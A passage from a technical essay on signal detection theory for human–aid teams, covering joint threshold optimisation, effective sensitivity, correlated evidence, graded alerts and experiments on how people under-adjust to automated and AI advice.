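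That precaution is not always enough, because the method can also stop at a suboptimal solution in which the aid is useful. Suppose that 40% of cases contain a signal and that both errors are equally bad, so η is 1.5. The aid sorts cases into three groups: half of the signals look clearly dangerous, half of the noise cases look clearly harmless, and the rest look equally unclear. It can only output yes or no, so it must treat the unclear cases like one of the other groups. Using only their own evidence, the human is right 80% of the time for both signals and noise.

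If the aid alerts only for the clearly dangerous cases, the human should accept every alert and judge the rest. The human then judges all of the noise cases and half of the signals, or 80% of cases, and gets a fifth of them wrong, so the team's error rate is 16%. If the aid also alerts for the unclear cases, the human should accept every "no signal" and judge the alerts. The human then judges all of the signals and half of the noise cases, or 70% of cases, so the team's error rate is 14%.

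The second arrangement is better, but the alternating method won't find it if it starts from the aid's lone optimum. Alone, the aid does best by alerting only for clear dangers, with an error rate of 20% instead of 30%. The human then learns to accept all alerts. While the human does so, alerting for unclear cases too would raise the team's error rate from 16% to 36%, so the method leaves the aid unchanged. To reach the better arrangement, the aid must start alerting for unclear cases at the same time as the human stops accepting alerts without question.

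### Searching from many starting points

A global search deals with this problem by running the same procedure repeatedly:

1. Choose starting values for the aid's threshold that are spread over the whole range.
2. From each one, run the alternating method, or move all the thresholds together in whatever direction lowers the cost.
3. Compare the costs at which the runs end, and keep the cheapest solution.

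In the three-group example, two starting points are enough. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) describes the ideal method, which is to find every solution of the coupled equations and choose the one with the lowest cost. It is hard to know when every solution has been found, because even a hundred runs that all end at the same solution don't prove that it is the only one.

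In team problems where the cost is quadratic and the best rules are linear, the cost surface has a single minimum, so a person-by-person optimum is also the joint optimum. Detection problems have no such guarantee. In *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) consider the real difficulty to be that, although person-by-person optima are relatively easy to find, no simple test shows whether one of them is the best for the team.

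Larger networks can call for more elaborate searches. Kyriakides and Cochran (2006), in *Threshold optimization for distributed detection using particle filtering methods*, adapted particle filtering, a simulation technique that follows a population of candidate values, to move sets of thresholds towards the best ones. For detectors in a chain, Tang, Pattipati and Kleinman (1991), in *Optimization of detection networks. I. Tandem structures*, treated the problem as control of a multistage process and derived necessary and sufficient conditions for the optimum. For one human and one aid, a sweep is enough if their evidence is conditionally independent. It takes a fraction of a second and finds the joint optimum as precisely as the spacing of the settings allows.

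### What happens without independence

In principle, an aid could alert for any set of observations, even one that includes mildly suspicious observations but excludes very suspicious ones. The sweep is sufficient because, under conditional independence, some optimal rule is always a threshold on the likelihood ratio, so the engineer only has to decide where to set the threshold.

Tsitsiklis and Athans studied a problem in which two sensors' observations may be related in any way. Each sensor observes one of a finite number of values and sends a yes or no to a centre, which reports a signal only if both answers are yes. They proved that deciding whether some pair of rules for the sensors keeps the probability of error below a given level is NP-complete. No known method solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.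 Finding the best pair of rules is at least as hard. The problem remains NP-complete even if someone who saw both observations could always tell whether there was a signal, and even if the centre may choose its own way of combining the two answers.

Conditional independence makes the search much smaller. If each sensor can observe 20 different values, it has 2²⁰ possible rules, and the two together have about 1.1 trillion combinations. With conditional independence, only 21 threshold rules per sensor could be optimal, which leaves 441 combinations to check.

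This theorem concerns two sensors that report to a centre with no evidence of its own, not a single aid that reports to a human. But when the evidence is dependent, thresholds can also fail to be optimal for an aid and a human, as an example adapted from Tsitsiklis shows. Suppose software gives an X-ray image a danger score from 1 to 4. The screener sees the same image and can tell only whether the score is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4), but also has other evidence to weigh against it. The alert is most informative if it shows whether the score is the higher one in its half, so the software should alert at 2 and 4 but not at 1 or 3, even though 3 is more suspicious than 2. The screener could then work out the exact score. With any single cutoff, there would be at least two scores the screener couldn't tell apart.

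Few engineers would want to install such an aid, and few screeners would understand it. A practical compromise is to consider only threshold rules and optimise those jointly, accepting some loss. Sandell (1984) reports in *Sensor Correlation and Data Fusion Theory* that Lauer and Sandell did this for sensors with correlated signals. Finding the fully optimal rules would have required solving two coupled equations whose unknowns are functions instead of single numbers. For one aid and one human, the sweep still works under this restriction, as long as the engineer knows how their evidence is related and accounts for this when working out the human's best response to each aid setting.

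NP-completeness also describes the worst case, and real checkpoints may be easier to optimize. Tsitsiklis thought the alternating method might perform acceptably on practical problems with dependent evidence, but knew of no one who had tested it computationally.

### Evidence that arrives over time

So far, each member has looked once and then decided. But a collision warning system tracks another vehicle continuously and can alert at any moment. Waiting brings better evidence but leaves less time to act. Abraham Wald solved this problem for a single observer. After each observation, the observer updates the probability that a signal is present. The observer answers "signal" if the probability is above an upper threshold, answers "no signal" if it is below a lower one, and otherwise keeps looking.

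Sandell illustrates the two-observer version with a pair of aircraft that search an area for targets and keep radio silence to avoid detection. The longer each aircraft stays, the more reliable its judgement becomes, but the greater the risk that the enemy will find it. Although the two can't communicate, their best thresholds are linked because they share the consequences of any mistakes. For example, if it is tolerable for one to be wrong but disastrous for both to be, each should be more careful the less reliable the other is.

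Teneketzis showed that each observer should still use two thresholds at every step, though these change over time. If the search lasts at most N steps, each observer needs only one threshold at the last step, because continuing is no longer possible. Together they have 4N − 2 thresholds (38 for a ten-step search), which must satisfy as many coupled equations. With no time limit, there are constant thresholds that neither observer can improve alone, but finding them means solving two linked sets of equations. Sandell's team found this so hard that they developed a simpler approximate method. The best thresholds also depend on how delay is penalized. Veeravalli (1992) studied teams that are penalized for each time step they take together, and showed that the best thresholds then move steadily towards a limit.

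*On computing optimal thresholds in decentralized sequential hypothesis testing* (Cui and Mahajan, 2015) compares two ways of finding constant thresholds for two observers who don't communicate. Orthogonal search is the alternating method, which solves a full Wald problem in each round. Direct search calculates the cost of a set of thresholds and adjusts them all together, using a standard method that needs no derivatives. It found a lower-cost solution than orthogonal search in 488 of 500 randomly generated problems. In one example, it reached a cost of 0.436, compared with 0.455 for orthogonal search.

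Another of their tests suggests that at least part of the gap between the two methods comes from numerical approximation rather than from the alternating method getting stuck. When the penalty for two mistakes is exactly twice the penalty for one, the problem splits into two separate problems, and the alternating method cannot get stuck. It still reached a cost of 0.428, while direct search found the true optimum of 0.406. That shortfall must come from the approximations used within each round. Neither method is guaranteed to find the joint optimum, since both can end at a solution that is only locally the best.

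### When silence becomes a message

Unlike the silent aircraft, an aid sends its verdict to someone who is still deciding. Nayyar and Teneketzis (2009), in *A Sequential Problem in Decentralized Detection with Communication*, studied a sender who can make several observations before sending one final yes or no to a receiver, who may then collect evidence before deciding. They found that the sender's best rule may not have the two-threshold form.

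In one example, signals and noise are equally likely. The sender's first observation reveals the truth with probability 40% and otherwise gives no information. The sender can wait for a second observation, but each delay carries a penalty. The receiver can learn the truth with certainty by checking, but this carries a large penalty. The penalty for a mistake is so high that the receiver always checks unless the sender's message leaves no doubt about the truth.

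Suppose a delay carries a loss of 1 unit, a check carries a loss of 4, and the second observation is uninformative 90% of the time. The best two-threshold rule is then to report at once if certain and otherwise wait, which gives an expected loss of 2.88. Waiting when unsure usually adds a delay without sparing the receiver a check, because the second observation rarely helps.

A stranger rule lowers the expected cost to 2.60. The sender immediately says "signal" if certain there is one, and "no signal" if unsure. The receiver has learned that "no signal" means "check for yourself". If certain there is only noise, the sender says nothing at first, and the receiver recognises the silence and waits for the final message. The sender therefore delays only when certain there is no signal, whereas Wald's lone observer would delay only when unsure.

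The rule works because silence also informs the receiver, which effectively gives the sender three messages at the first step. A two-threshold rule always uses silence for the uncertain cases, while the stranger rule uses it for a less common case, so the pair incurs a delay less often. Nayyar and Teneketzis (2010), in *Decentralized Detection with Signaling*, found the same effect when each of two observers can see the other's final message. With illustrative costs in their example, the cost is 1.75 under the best two-threshold rule and 1.625 under a rule of the stranger kind.

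In the 2009 model, the sender never needs more than four thresholds at any step. These divide the sender's beliefs into at most five ranges, in which the sender is silent, says "signal", is silent, says "no signal", and is silent again. The receiver still needs only two thresholds at a time, although their values depend on the messages so far. A search must therefore allow the sender up to four thresholds to be sure of including the joint optimum, since a search over two per member can miss it however many starting points it uses.

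Alternating between sender and receiver would again lead only to a person-by-person optimum. Nayyar and Teneketzis broke the joint problem into smaller ones for the version in which the receiver waits for the final message before making its own observations. Once the message arrives, the receiver faces an ordinary Wald problem with a known solution, so only the sender's thresholds remain unknown. A designer can choose these one time step at a time, keeping track of what the sender probably believes if it has not yet sent a message. Each step is still a difficult optimisation, though Nayyar and Teneketzis expected the smaller problems to be easier to approximate than the whole.

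## How much a well-set pair gains and what wrong settings cost

Expected cost depends on how common signals are and how bad each error is, so it is awkward for comparing pairs. *Effective sensitivity*, d′_eff, removes most of that dependence. It is the d′ of a single detector that would perform as well as the human and the aid together, calculated by applying the usual d′ formula to the pair's final hit rate and false-alarm rate. Meyer and Kuchar treat it as a function of five quantities: the two members' sensitivities, their cutoffs, and the correlation between their evidence. They calculated its highest possible value with the best cutoffs and zero correlation.

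### The ceiling and the loss from a yes or no

Suppose first that the aid passes on its evidence in full, as a number. Under conditional independence, the human should add the two log likelihood ratios, each of which is a member's evidence multiplied by that member's d′. The average of this sum differs between signals and noise by d′_H² + d′_A², where H stands for the human and A for the aid. The variance of the sum is also d′_H² + d′_A². Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the ceiling, which Meyer and Kuchar take from Pollack and Madans:

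d′_max = √(d′_H² + d′_A²)

An alert conveys less than the number behind it, so a pair with a binary aid must fall short of this. No simple formula gives the exact shortfall, so Meyer and Kuchar swept through the aid's cutoffs for each combination of sensitivities and recorded the highest d′_eff. They fitted a curve to the results by subtracting a term from the ceiling:

d′_eff ≈ √(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3 d′_H d′_A)

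With the best-fitting coefficient of 0.3024, the formula accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the computed values. The table compares the formula's values with the computed values for a human with a d′ of 1.

| Aid's d′ | Better member alone | Pair, computed | Pair, approximation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.10 | 2.24 |

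The approximation is good when the members are about equal, but it becomes misleading as they diverge. If the weaker member's d′ is less than 0.3 times the stronger member's, it predicts that the pair will do worse than the stronger member alone. That is impossible with the best settings, because the human could ignore a weak aid or always follow a strong one. The approximation also treats the two members as interchangeable, but in the computed values an aid adds 8% to a human who is twice as sensitive, while a human adds only 3% to an aid that is twice as sensitive. The gain is smaller in the second case because most of the pair's evidence comes from the aid and is reduced to a yes or no.

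The formula also assumes, as *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* notes, that the engineer has given the aid its best cutoff.

### Why similar abilities gain most

At best, the square of a pair's sensitivity equals the sum of the squares of its members' sensitivities. Two equally sensitive members can therefore be 41% more sensitive together than either is alone. If one member is half as sensitive as the other, it contributes only a quarter as much to the sum, and the pair is at most 12% more sensitive than its better member.

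Counting cases shows why a much weaker human adds so little. Suppose the aid has a d′ of 2, the human has a d′ of 1, signals and noise are equally common, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. Of 1,000 signals, the aid catches 841 and misses 159. A human with the best cutoffs catches 19 of those misses but wrongly overrules 13 of the correct alerts. The net gain is about 6 signals, and the human has to examine every case to achieve it.

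The same pattern appears when an AI system is much more accurate than the people it works with. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the human participants, and combining the two added 0.1 to 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy, depending on the method. The combined systems used the AI's answer for roughly 93% to 99% of items. Many of the items the AI got wrong were also hard for people.

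Depending on what the decision requires, a small gain in sensitivity can be worth a lot and a large one very little. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms for 1% of healthy people. If only one flags a patient, and nobody consults the other, the probability that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the probability is 83.1%. Where treatment requires near certainty, a flag from either one alone would never justify it, so each has almost no value without the other.

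### Shifting too little or too much

These gains require the human to set the right gap between the two cutoffs. Meyer and Kuchar varied the ratio of the actual gap between the log thresholds to the best gap. At a ratio of 0 the human ignores the aid, and at 1 the human gives it the right weight. The higher the ratio, the more blindly the human follows the aid. The next table applies the equations to a human with a d′ of 1, again with equally common signals and equally bad errors, and with the aid's cutoff at the midpoint.

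| Ratio of actual to best gap | Aid's d′ = 0.5 | Aid's d′ = 1 | Aid's d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.30 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Better member alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

When the human and the aid are equally good, the pair beats either one alone at every ratio above 0, however badly the human misjudges the aid. With the weak aid, the human does better alone once the ratio exceeds about 2.1. With the strong aid, the pair does worse than the aid alone if the ratio is below 0.7. For an aid with a d′ of 3, that minimum rises to about 0.87.

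Whether the human shifts too little or too much determines which member the pair can do worse than. Suppose both thresholds move from η by the same fraction of the best shift. A human who shifts too little changes an answer only when the aid's evidence more than justifies it, so the pair does at least as well as the human alone. A human who shifts too much overrules the aid only when their own evidence is stronger than necessary, so the pair does at least as well as the aid alone. The pair can therefore do worse than its better member only when the human underuses a better aid or overuses a worse one. Both mistakes do more harm as the members' abilities diverge, because the best possible gain shrinks and the gap between the members grows.

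People tend to make the first of these mistakes. According to *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, participants used an aid almost optimally when its accuracy was close to chance, but became highly inefficient as its reliability increased.

Clinical data contain both outcomes. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, analysed seven data sets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and then made a final decision. They proved that if clinicians always keep a diagnosis the AI agrees with, the pair outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone if and only if the clinician is right more often than not when keeping a diagnosis the AI disagrees with, and the AI is right more often than not when the clinician switches to its diagnosis.

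In four of the seven data sets, clinicians were less accurate than the AI both alone and with its help. With knee scans, for example, clinicians were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI, which was right 80% of the time. By Meyer and Kuchar's approximation, the pair could have reached about 84% if their errors had been independent, diseased and healthy knees equally common, and neither member biased towards one answer. The clinicians seem to have given the AI too little weight. When the clinician was wrong about a knee and the AI was right, the clinician switched in only 46 of 284 decisions. In the other three data sets too, clinicians who were wrong usually kept their diagnosis when the AI was right. Campagner and colleagues call the result a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it, but their counts fit that explanation less well.

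The largest gain came where the human and the AI were almost equally accurate. Orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures were right 79% of the time alone and 88% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 78% of the time. On the same assumptions, the approximation gives 85% and the ceiling is 87%. The data set has only 288 decisions, so chance could explain why the aided orthopaedists scored slightly above the ceiling.

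A wrong setting for the aid does less damage if the human notices it and adjusts. When both members have a d′ of 1 and signals and errors are balanced as before, the human alone is wrong in 30.9% of cases and the best pair in 25.8%. Moving the aid's cutoff from 0 to 1 raises the pair's error rate to 27.6% if the human adapts and to 29.5% if the human keeps the old cutoffs. With the aid's cutoff at 2, a human who keeps the old cutoffs is wrong in 34% of cases, which is worse than having no aid. This happens because the aid is silent in almost every case, and the human still treats silence as evidence that there is no signal.

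### When the evidence overlaps

All of these figures assume conditional independence. Correlated evidence lowers them, because part of what the aid contributes is something the human already knows. Amin and colleagues split the AI's evidence into a part that can be predicted from the human's evidence and a part that is new, and only the new part adds to what the human can achieve. Applied to two detectors with normal evidence that correlates at ρ within each state, their decomposition gives a new ceiling:

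d′_max = √[(d′_H² + d′_A² − 2ρ d′_H d′_A) / (1 − ρ²)]

For two members with a d′ of 1, the ceiling falls from 1.41 with no correlation to 1.26 at ρ = 0.25 and 1.15 at ρ = 0.5. Unequal pairs have less to lose and lose it sooner. If one member is half as sensitive as the other, the gain vanishes completely at ρ = 0.5. In general it vanishes when ρ equals the weaker d′ divided by the stronger, since the weaker member's evidence is then just a noisier copy of the stronger one's. (At still higher correlations the formula shows a gain again, because the weaker member's evidence then reveals some of the noise in the stronger one's, and an ideal observer could subtract it. Amin and colleagues' model of shared information sources excludes this range.)

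A human who treats overlapping evidence as independent counts the shared part twice. With a d′ of 1 for the human, 0.5 for the aid and ρ = 0.5, adding the two log likelihood ratios gives a d′_eff of 0.94, which is worse than ignoring the aid. Amin and colleagues studied this mistake, known as correlation neglect, in a human who estimates a quantity. When the overlap is small, a human who makes the mistake still benefits from the AI. When it is moderate, the AI helps only if it is sufficiently capable, and a weak one does harm. When it is large, the assisted human is never the best choice, and the decision should go to whichever of the two is better alone.

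The errors of people and AI systems are much more strongly correlated on some tasks than on others. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* compares human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The human and model errors correlated at 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, but at only 0.22 on predictions of the results of social science experiments. Prompting the models to reason as contrarians reduced the correlations to 0.50 on ForecastBench and −0.34 on the experiments. Even then, a cautious combination of the human and model forecasts had a squared error less than 1% lower than that of the best forecast from human evidence alone on ForecastBench, and about 6% lower on the experiments.

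Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals*, model a pair whose members each give an answer and a graded confidence, which a fixed rule combines. Each member's evidence is normally distributed, with equal widths. The correlation between their errors is high when both members are wrong about the same cases. The paper states that no such rule can beat the better member once this correlation reaches a sharp limit, and that for two equally accurate members the limit is about equal to their accuracy.

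The proof supports much less than this. Guo and colleagues note that their formula is exact only near chance. For two members with the same accuracy a, it gives a correlation limit of a²/(1 − a). This is 0.5 at chance, but above 62% accuracy it exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. They nevertheless apply the simpler version to members who are right 80% of the time, which gives a limit of 0.8, and they also state that nearly perfect members need almost uncorrelated errors. The argument for impossibility has another gap. It sets the limit at the point where, when the members disagree, their confidence is no better a guide than always siding with the more accurate one. If they are equally accurate, always siding with one is no better than tossing a coin. With jointly normal evidence, confidence beats a coin toss at any correlation below 1, as the ceiling formula also implies. Two equally good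 members can therefore always gain something in theory, though at high correlations the gain may be too small to matter.

Their data do show that low correlation goes with larger gains. They examined 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI model on an image-sorting task with 16 categories, and put the limit for this task at a correlation of about 0.19. The 2,153 pairs below the limit gained 4.2% in accuracy on average. The 1,847 pairs at or above it gained 0.3%, with a confidence interval from −0.2% to 0.8%. That result is consistent with either no gain or a gain that shrinks gradually as the correlation rises.

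### How much a graded output recovers

An aid can avoid some of the loss from a yes-or-no answer by reporting how likely a signal is. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested *likelihood alarm displays*, which encode the likelihood of an event in the alert itself. Participants did a tracking task and also judged whether four displayed numbers came from a signal or from noise. A simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, by colour in one version and by synthetic speech in the other. The displays helped participants divide their attention between the tasks and gave them information they used in their decisions, without necessarily demanding more attention. Later experiments compared different numbers of likelihood levels. For example, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared two, three and four levels in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*.

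In theory, a human with a graded aid needs a separate threshold for each level of the aid's output, and Bayes' rule gives each threshold just as it does for an alert and for no alert. The table gives the best results for a pair whose members each have a d′ of 1, when signals are as common as non-signals and misses are as bad as false alarms.

| Aid's output | d′_eff | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
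| No aid | 1.000 | 30.9% |
| Two levels | 1.302 | 25.8% |
| Three levels | 1.363 | 24.8% |
| Four levels | 1.385 | 24.4% |
| Full evidence | 1.414 | 24.0% |

Reducing the aid's evidence to a yes or no loses some sensitivity. Letting the aid report three levels recovers a little over half of that loss, and four levels recover about three quarters. These figures closely match those in the consultant example of Papastavrou, Pothiawala and Athans. For a very weak aid, two levels preserve 64% of the squared sensitivity it could add, three levels 81% and four 88%.

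So most of the benefit comes from having an aid at all, and most of the rest comes from the first extra level. A more sensitive pair loses more when the aid can only answer yes or no. If both members have a d′ of 2, the pair is wrong in 9.7% of cases with a binary aid and 7.9% with full evidence, so the binary output causes almost a fifth of the pair's errors. Full evidence also removes the need to set thresholds jointly, because the aid has no threshold and the human compares the combined likelihood ratio with η, as a lone detector would. But the human must then know how much evidence each value of the aid's output provides, which is harder to learn than the meaning of one alert.

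### An aid with no say

Allen and Kessel (2002) argued that an aid wholly subordinate to the operator serves no purpose, although designers often reassure operators that the aid only advises and the person remains in charge. Complete subordination here means that the operator inspects every case and accepts the aid's verdict only if their own inspection confirms it, so the final decision is always the one they would have made alone.

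The formulas give the same result as Allen and Kessel for this operator. The ratio of actual to best gap is 0, and d′_eff equals d′_H however good the aid is. As with the control room alarm that nobody listens to, neither retuning the aid nor making it more sensitive helps.

But the human can have the final say without this kind of subordination. The human makes the decision in every pair in the tables above, and a pair with equal members can still raise d′ from 1 to 1.30. To achieve that gain, the operator should let the aid reverse their first verdict in 24% of cases. About 60% of these reversals correct a mistake, and the other 40% turn a right answer into a wrong one. An operator who remembers the harmful reversals may well decide to rely only on their own judgment, and will then lose the whole gain.

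The argument against treating the aid as just an adviser is strongest when the aid is much better than the operator. If an operator with a d′ of 1 treats an aid with a d′ of 2 this way, and shifts their threshold only half as far as they should, the two together score 1.86, compared with 2.00 for the aid alone. Even perfect use of the aid would raise the score only to 2.06. When the aid is much weaker than the operator, treating it as an adviser loses little because there is little to gain from it.

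Meyer and Kuchar point out that an aid can be worth having even if detection does not improve, because it can help people keep track of a situation or reduce the effort of monitoring it. "No purpose" is therefore too strong for aids that do more than inform a single verdict. However, an operator who relies on the aid to decide where to look no longer inspects every case equally, so the aid is no longer wholly subordinate.

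## How far people move their thresholds when an aid speaks

The best gap between the human's two cutoffs can be calculated, as can the loss from using the wrong gap. To find out what people do, experimenters fix an aid's hit and false-alarm rates, give people a few hundred cases to judge, and measure how much their answers depend on the aid. In most of these experiments, people moved their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough.

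### Measuring the two cutoffs

Nobody can observe a cutoff directly, so the experimenter infers it from a person's answers. This means separating the cases with an alert from those without one and counting hits and false alarms in each group. The cutoff for each group is then

c = −½ [z(P_D) + z(P_F)]

where P_D and P_F are the person's own rates in that group. Multiplying each cutoff by the person's d′ gives the two log thresholds, and the experimenter compares the gap between them with the best gap.

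If an aid is right for 93% of signals and 93% of noise cases, the best gap is 2 × ln(93/7), or 5.2. If η is 1, a person with a d′ of 2 should use cutoffs of −1.29 after an alert and +1.29 after no alert. Someone with a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31% after an alert has a cutoff of about −0.5, which is less than half of the way from 0 to −1.29.

It is harder to measure how far people move their thresholds when the aid is more accurate. In 100 cases, half of them signals, an aid that is right 93% of the time will raise only three or four false alerts. The person's false-alarm rate after an alert depends on those few cases, so a single answer can change it by 25 percentage points or more. Researchers therefore need many participants or very long sessions.

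### Useful and useless warnings

Even without an aid, people change their cutoffs too little when signals become rarer or misses more serious. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", after the usual symbol for a threshold. Meyer and Kuchar describe the same habit in people with aids. In three early experiments, participants listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated whether one was likely. The gap between their cutoffs for "likely" and "unlikely" cues was clearly smaller than the optimal gap, except when the cue was highly valid. Participants then seemed to pay less attention to the sound and give more weight to the cue, although the sound alone was still the better guide. In Murrell's experiment, people searched for a longer line among 16 lines, and a cue helped them only if it showed which group of four to look at.

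Two studies from 2001 tested how people respond to warnings that carry no information. Such a non-valid warning is equally likely whether or not there is danger, so the best threshold is the same with or without it. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students judge a visual signal in a simulated production task using a binary warning. The students adjusted only partly to the warning's validity and kept responding to non-valid warnings throughout the experiment. They found these warnings especially hard to ignore when they were integrated with the information being judged.

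Maltz and Meyer (2001), in *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task*, made it harder for people to get their own evidence. Participants saw a red or green cue and then a brief flash of a number showing a temperature. They were rewarded for continuing production when the system was intact and heavily penalized for continuing at a dangerous temperature. They tended to ignore non-valid and barely valid cues and to rely only on highly valid ones. But simply having cues changed their general willingness to take risks, even though there is no reason to change it in response to a useless cue.

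The different displays may explain why only one group kept responding to useless warnings. Maltz and Meyer's participants had already received the cue when they had to concentrate on the place where the number would appear.

Meyer also concluded that trust in a warning system may have two separate parts. *Compliance* is acting on an alert, and *reliance* is holding back when there is none. In terms of cutoffs, compliance is how far the cutoff falls after an alert, and reliance is how far it rises without one. A screener may comply a lot and rely little, or the reverse, and the gap between the two cutoffs is not enough to tell which.

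### About half the ideal shift

The most detailed measurements come from Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. In three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 participants, people judged whether an image of blue and orange dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, when the dominant colour made up about 52% of the dots. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, after practising both. Participants were told that the aid was right 93% of the time, saw its verdict before the image, and learned after every answer whether they had been right.

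On average, participants were wrong about 16% of the time when working alone and 10% with the aid. They would have done better by copying the aid, which was wrong 7% of the time. The aid raised their d′ by 0.54, and ideal use of its yes-or-no verdicts would have added a further 0.69.

Participants' average cutoffs were −0.54 and +0.60, while the ideal cutoffs were −1.19 and +1.19, so the gap between their cutoffs was 48% of the ideal gap. Correlated evidence cannot justify the smaller gap in this experiment. The program generated the aid's evidence without regard to how difficult each image was, so the participant's and the aid's errors were conditionally independent. Outside the laboratory, an aid's evidence often overlaps with the person's own, which can make a smaller shift sensible, and participants may have brought that habit with them.

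Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants' sensitivity with the predictions of seven rules for combining two judgements. The table gives the results for all three experiments together. A positive number means the rule would have done better than the participants.

| Rule | How it reaches an answer | Predicted minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages the evidence of both, weighted by sensitivity | +1.00 |
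| Uniform weighting | Averages the evidence of both, weighted equally | +0.92 |
| Best contingent cutoffs | Shifts the cutoff by the ideal amount | +0.69 |
| Either objects | Answers "signal" if either member does | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Always uses the more sensitive member's answer | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of cases, chosen at random | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement at random | −0.27 |

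Probability matching came closest, but participants can't have been using it. Someone who followed the aid in 93% of cases would appear to have far more extreme cutoffs than participants did, by about 1.4 on each side. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could still use the rule to roughly predict an aided operator's sensitivity.

The first and third experiments also tested whether a graded output helps. With each verdict, the aid displayed a number that was higher when its evidence was stronger. In theory, participants should have done much better with this number than with only a yes or no, but d′ rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in these experiments, about the same as the 0.55 in the second, where the aid gave only its verdict. The third experiment also awarded points for right answers, which made no clear difference.

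The way the aid presents its evidence doesn't seem to explain why people use it inefficiently. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley) tested whether a different format would help people combine the aid's judgements with their own. The formats included raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions (listed in Bartlett's 2018 *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*). Performance remained highly inefficient with all of them.

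Difficulty finding the right weights is also an unlikely explanation, since the table shows that equal weights would have done nearly as well as the best ones. Participants could also have used a simple rule, such as deferring to the aid only when its number was high. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that participants were avoiding the effort of reading and remembering the number, but their data are not enough to establish this.

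Douer and Meyer found a similar shortfall using another measure, the share of uncertainty about a person's answer that remains once the aid's output is known. It is 1 for a person who ignores the aid and 0 for one who always follows it. In their two experiments, the measured values correlated strongly with the theoretically best ones, except that people who were poor at the task and had a much better aid relied on it less than they should have.

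### Why better aids get worse use

*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's performance and the 60% aid did not. People still used the 60% aid most efficiently, because they rightly gave it little weight.

A person can use a better aid less efficiently even while making the same fraction of the ideal threshold shift. Suppose that signals and noise are equally common, the two errors are equally bad, and someone with a d′ of 2 always makes half of the ideal shift. With the 60% aid, this person is wrong in 15.5% of cases, and the lowest possible rate is 15.4%. With the 96% aid, the person is wrong in 5.2% of cases, and the lowest possible rate is 3.3%. The person would do better to copy the 96% aid, which is wrong in 4% of cases.

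*Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied both the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid, with 127 participants. They fell furthest short of the best possible result when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when a person has most reason to depend on the aid. The study concludes that people don't increase their dependence enough as the aid improves or their own task gets harder. Meyer's students made the opposite mistake by continuing to respond to useless warnings, but in both cases people's responses varied less than the quality of the aid did.

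### Small shifts or occasional obedience

A cutoff that seems to have moved part of the way may not have moved at all. For example, a person might judge every case from their own evidence and, when the aid disagrees, give way at random half the time. Alone, with a d′ of 2, this person has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. After an alert, they change half of their "no signal" answers to "signal", which raises the rates to 92% and 58%. The formula then gives a cutoff of −0.80, although the person's actual cutoff is still zero.

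Someone who actually moved the cutoff to −0.80 would have a hit rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 42%. A long experiment could distinguish this person from someone who occasionally obeys the aid, but an experiment in which each person sees three or four false alerts could not. Bartlett and McCarley fitted both accounts to their data and got scores of 2375 for shifting cutoffs and 2374 for occasional obedience. Lower scores are better, and a difference of at least 3 would have counted as considerable evidence.

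The researchers leaned towards the explanation that people shift their cutoffs too little in response to the aid. The alternative, that people sometimes give way to the aid, fitted the data best only if participants' rates of giving way were spread evenly from never to always. Too-small shifts were consistent across participants and matched what people do without an aid.

Their error rates leave some doubt, however. According to the equations, a person of average sensitivity who used the measured cutoffs on every trial would be wrong in about 7% of cases, but the participants were wrong in about 10%. Differences between people can explain part of this gap, because people who barely shift their cutoffs lose more accuracy than people who shift further gain. It could also be explained if participants did something less efficient than shifting a cutoff on some trials.

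The two accounts differ in when a person overrules the aid. A person with a shifted cutoff overrules it when their own evidence is strong, whereas a person who follows it at random is as likely to overrule it on an obvious case as on a doubtful one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes this difference measurable by treating advice-taking as a detection task in which the signal is correct advice. A hit means accepting correct advice when the person would otherwise have been wrong, and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice when they would otherwise have been right. People can then do badly either because they accept too little advice or because they can't tell good advice from bad.

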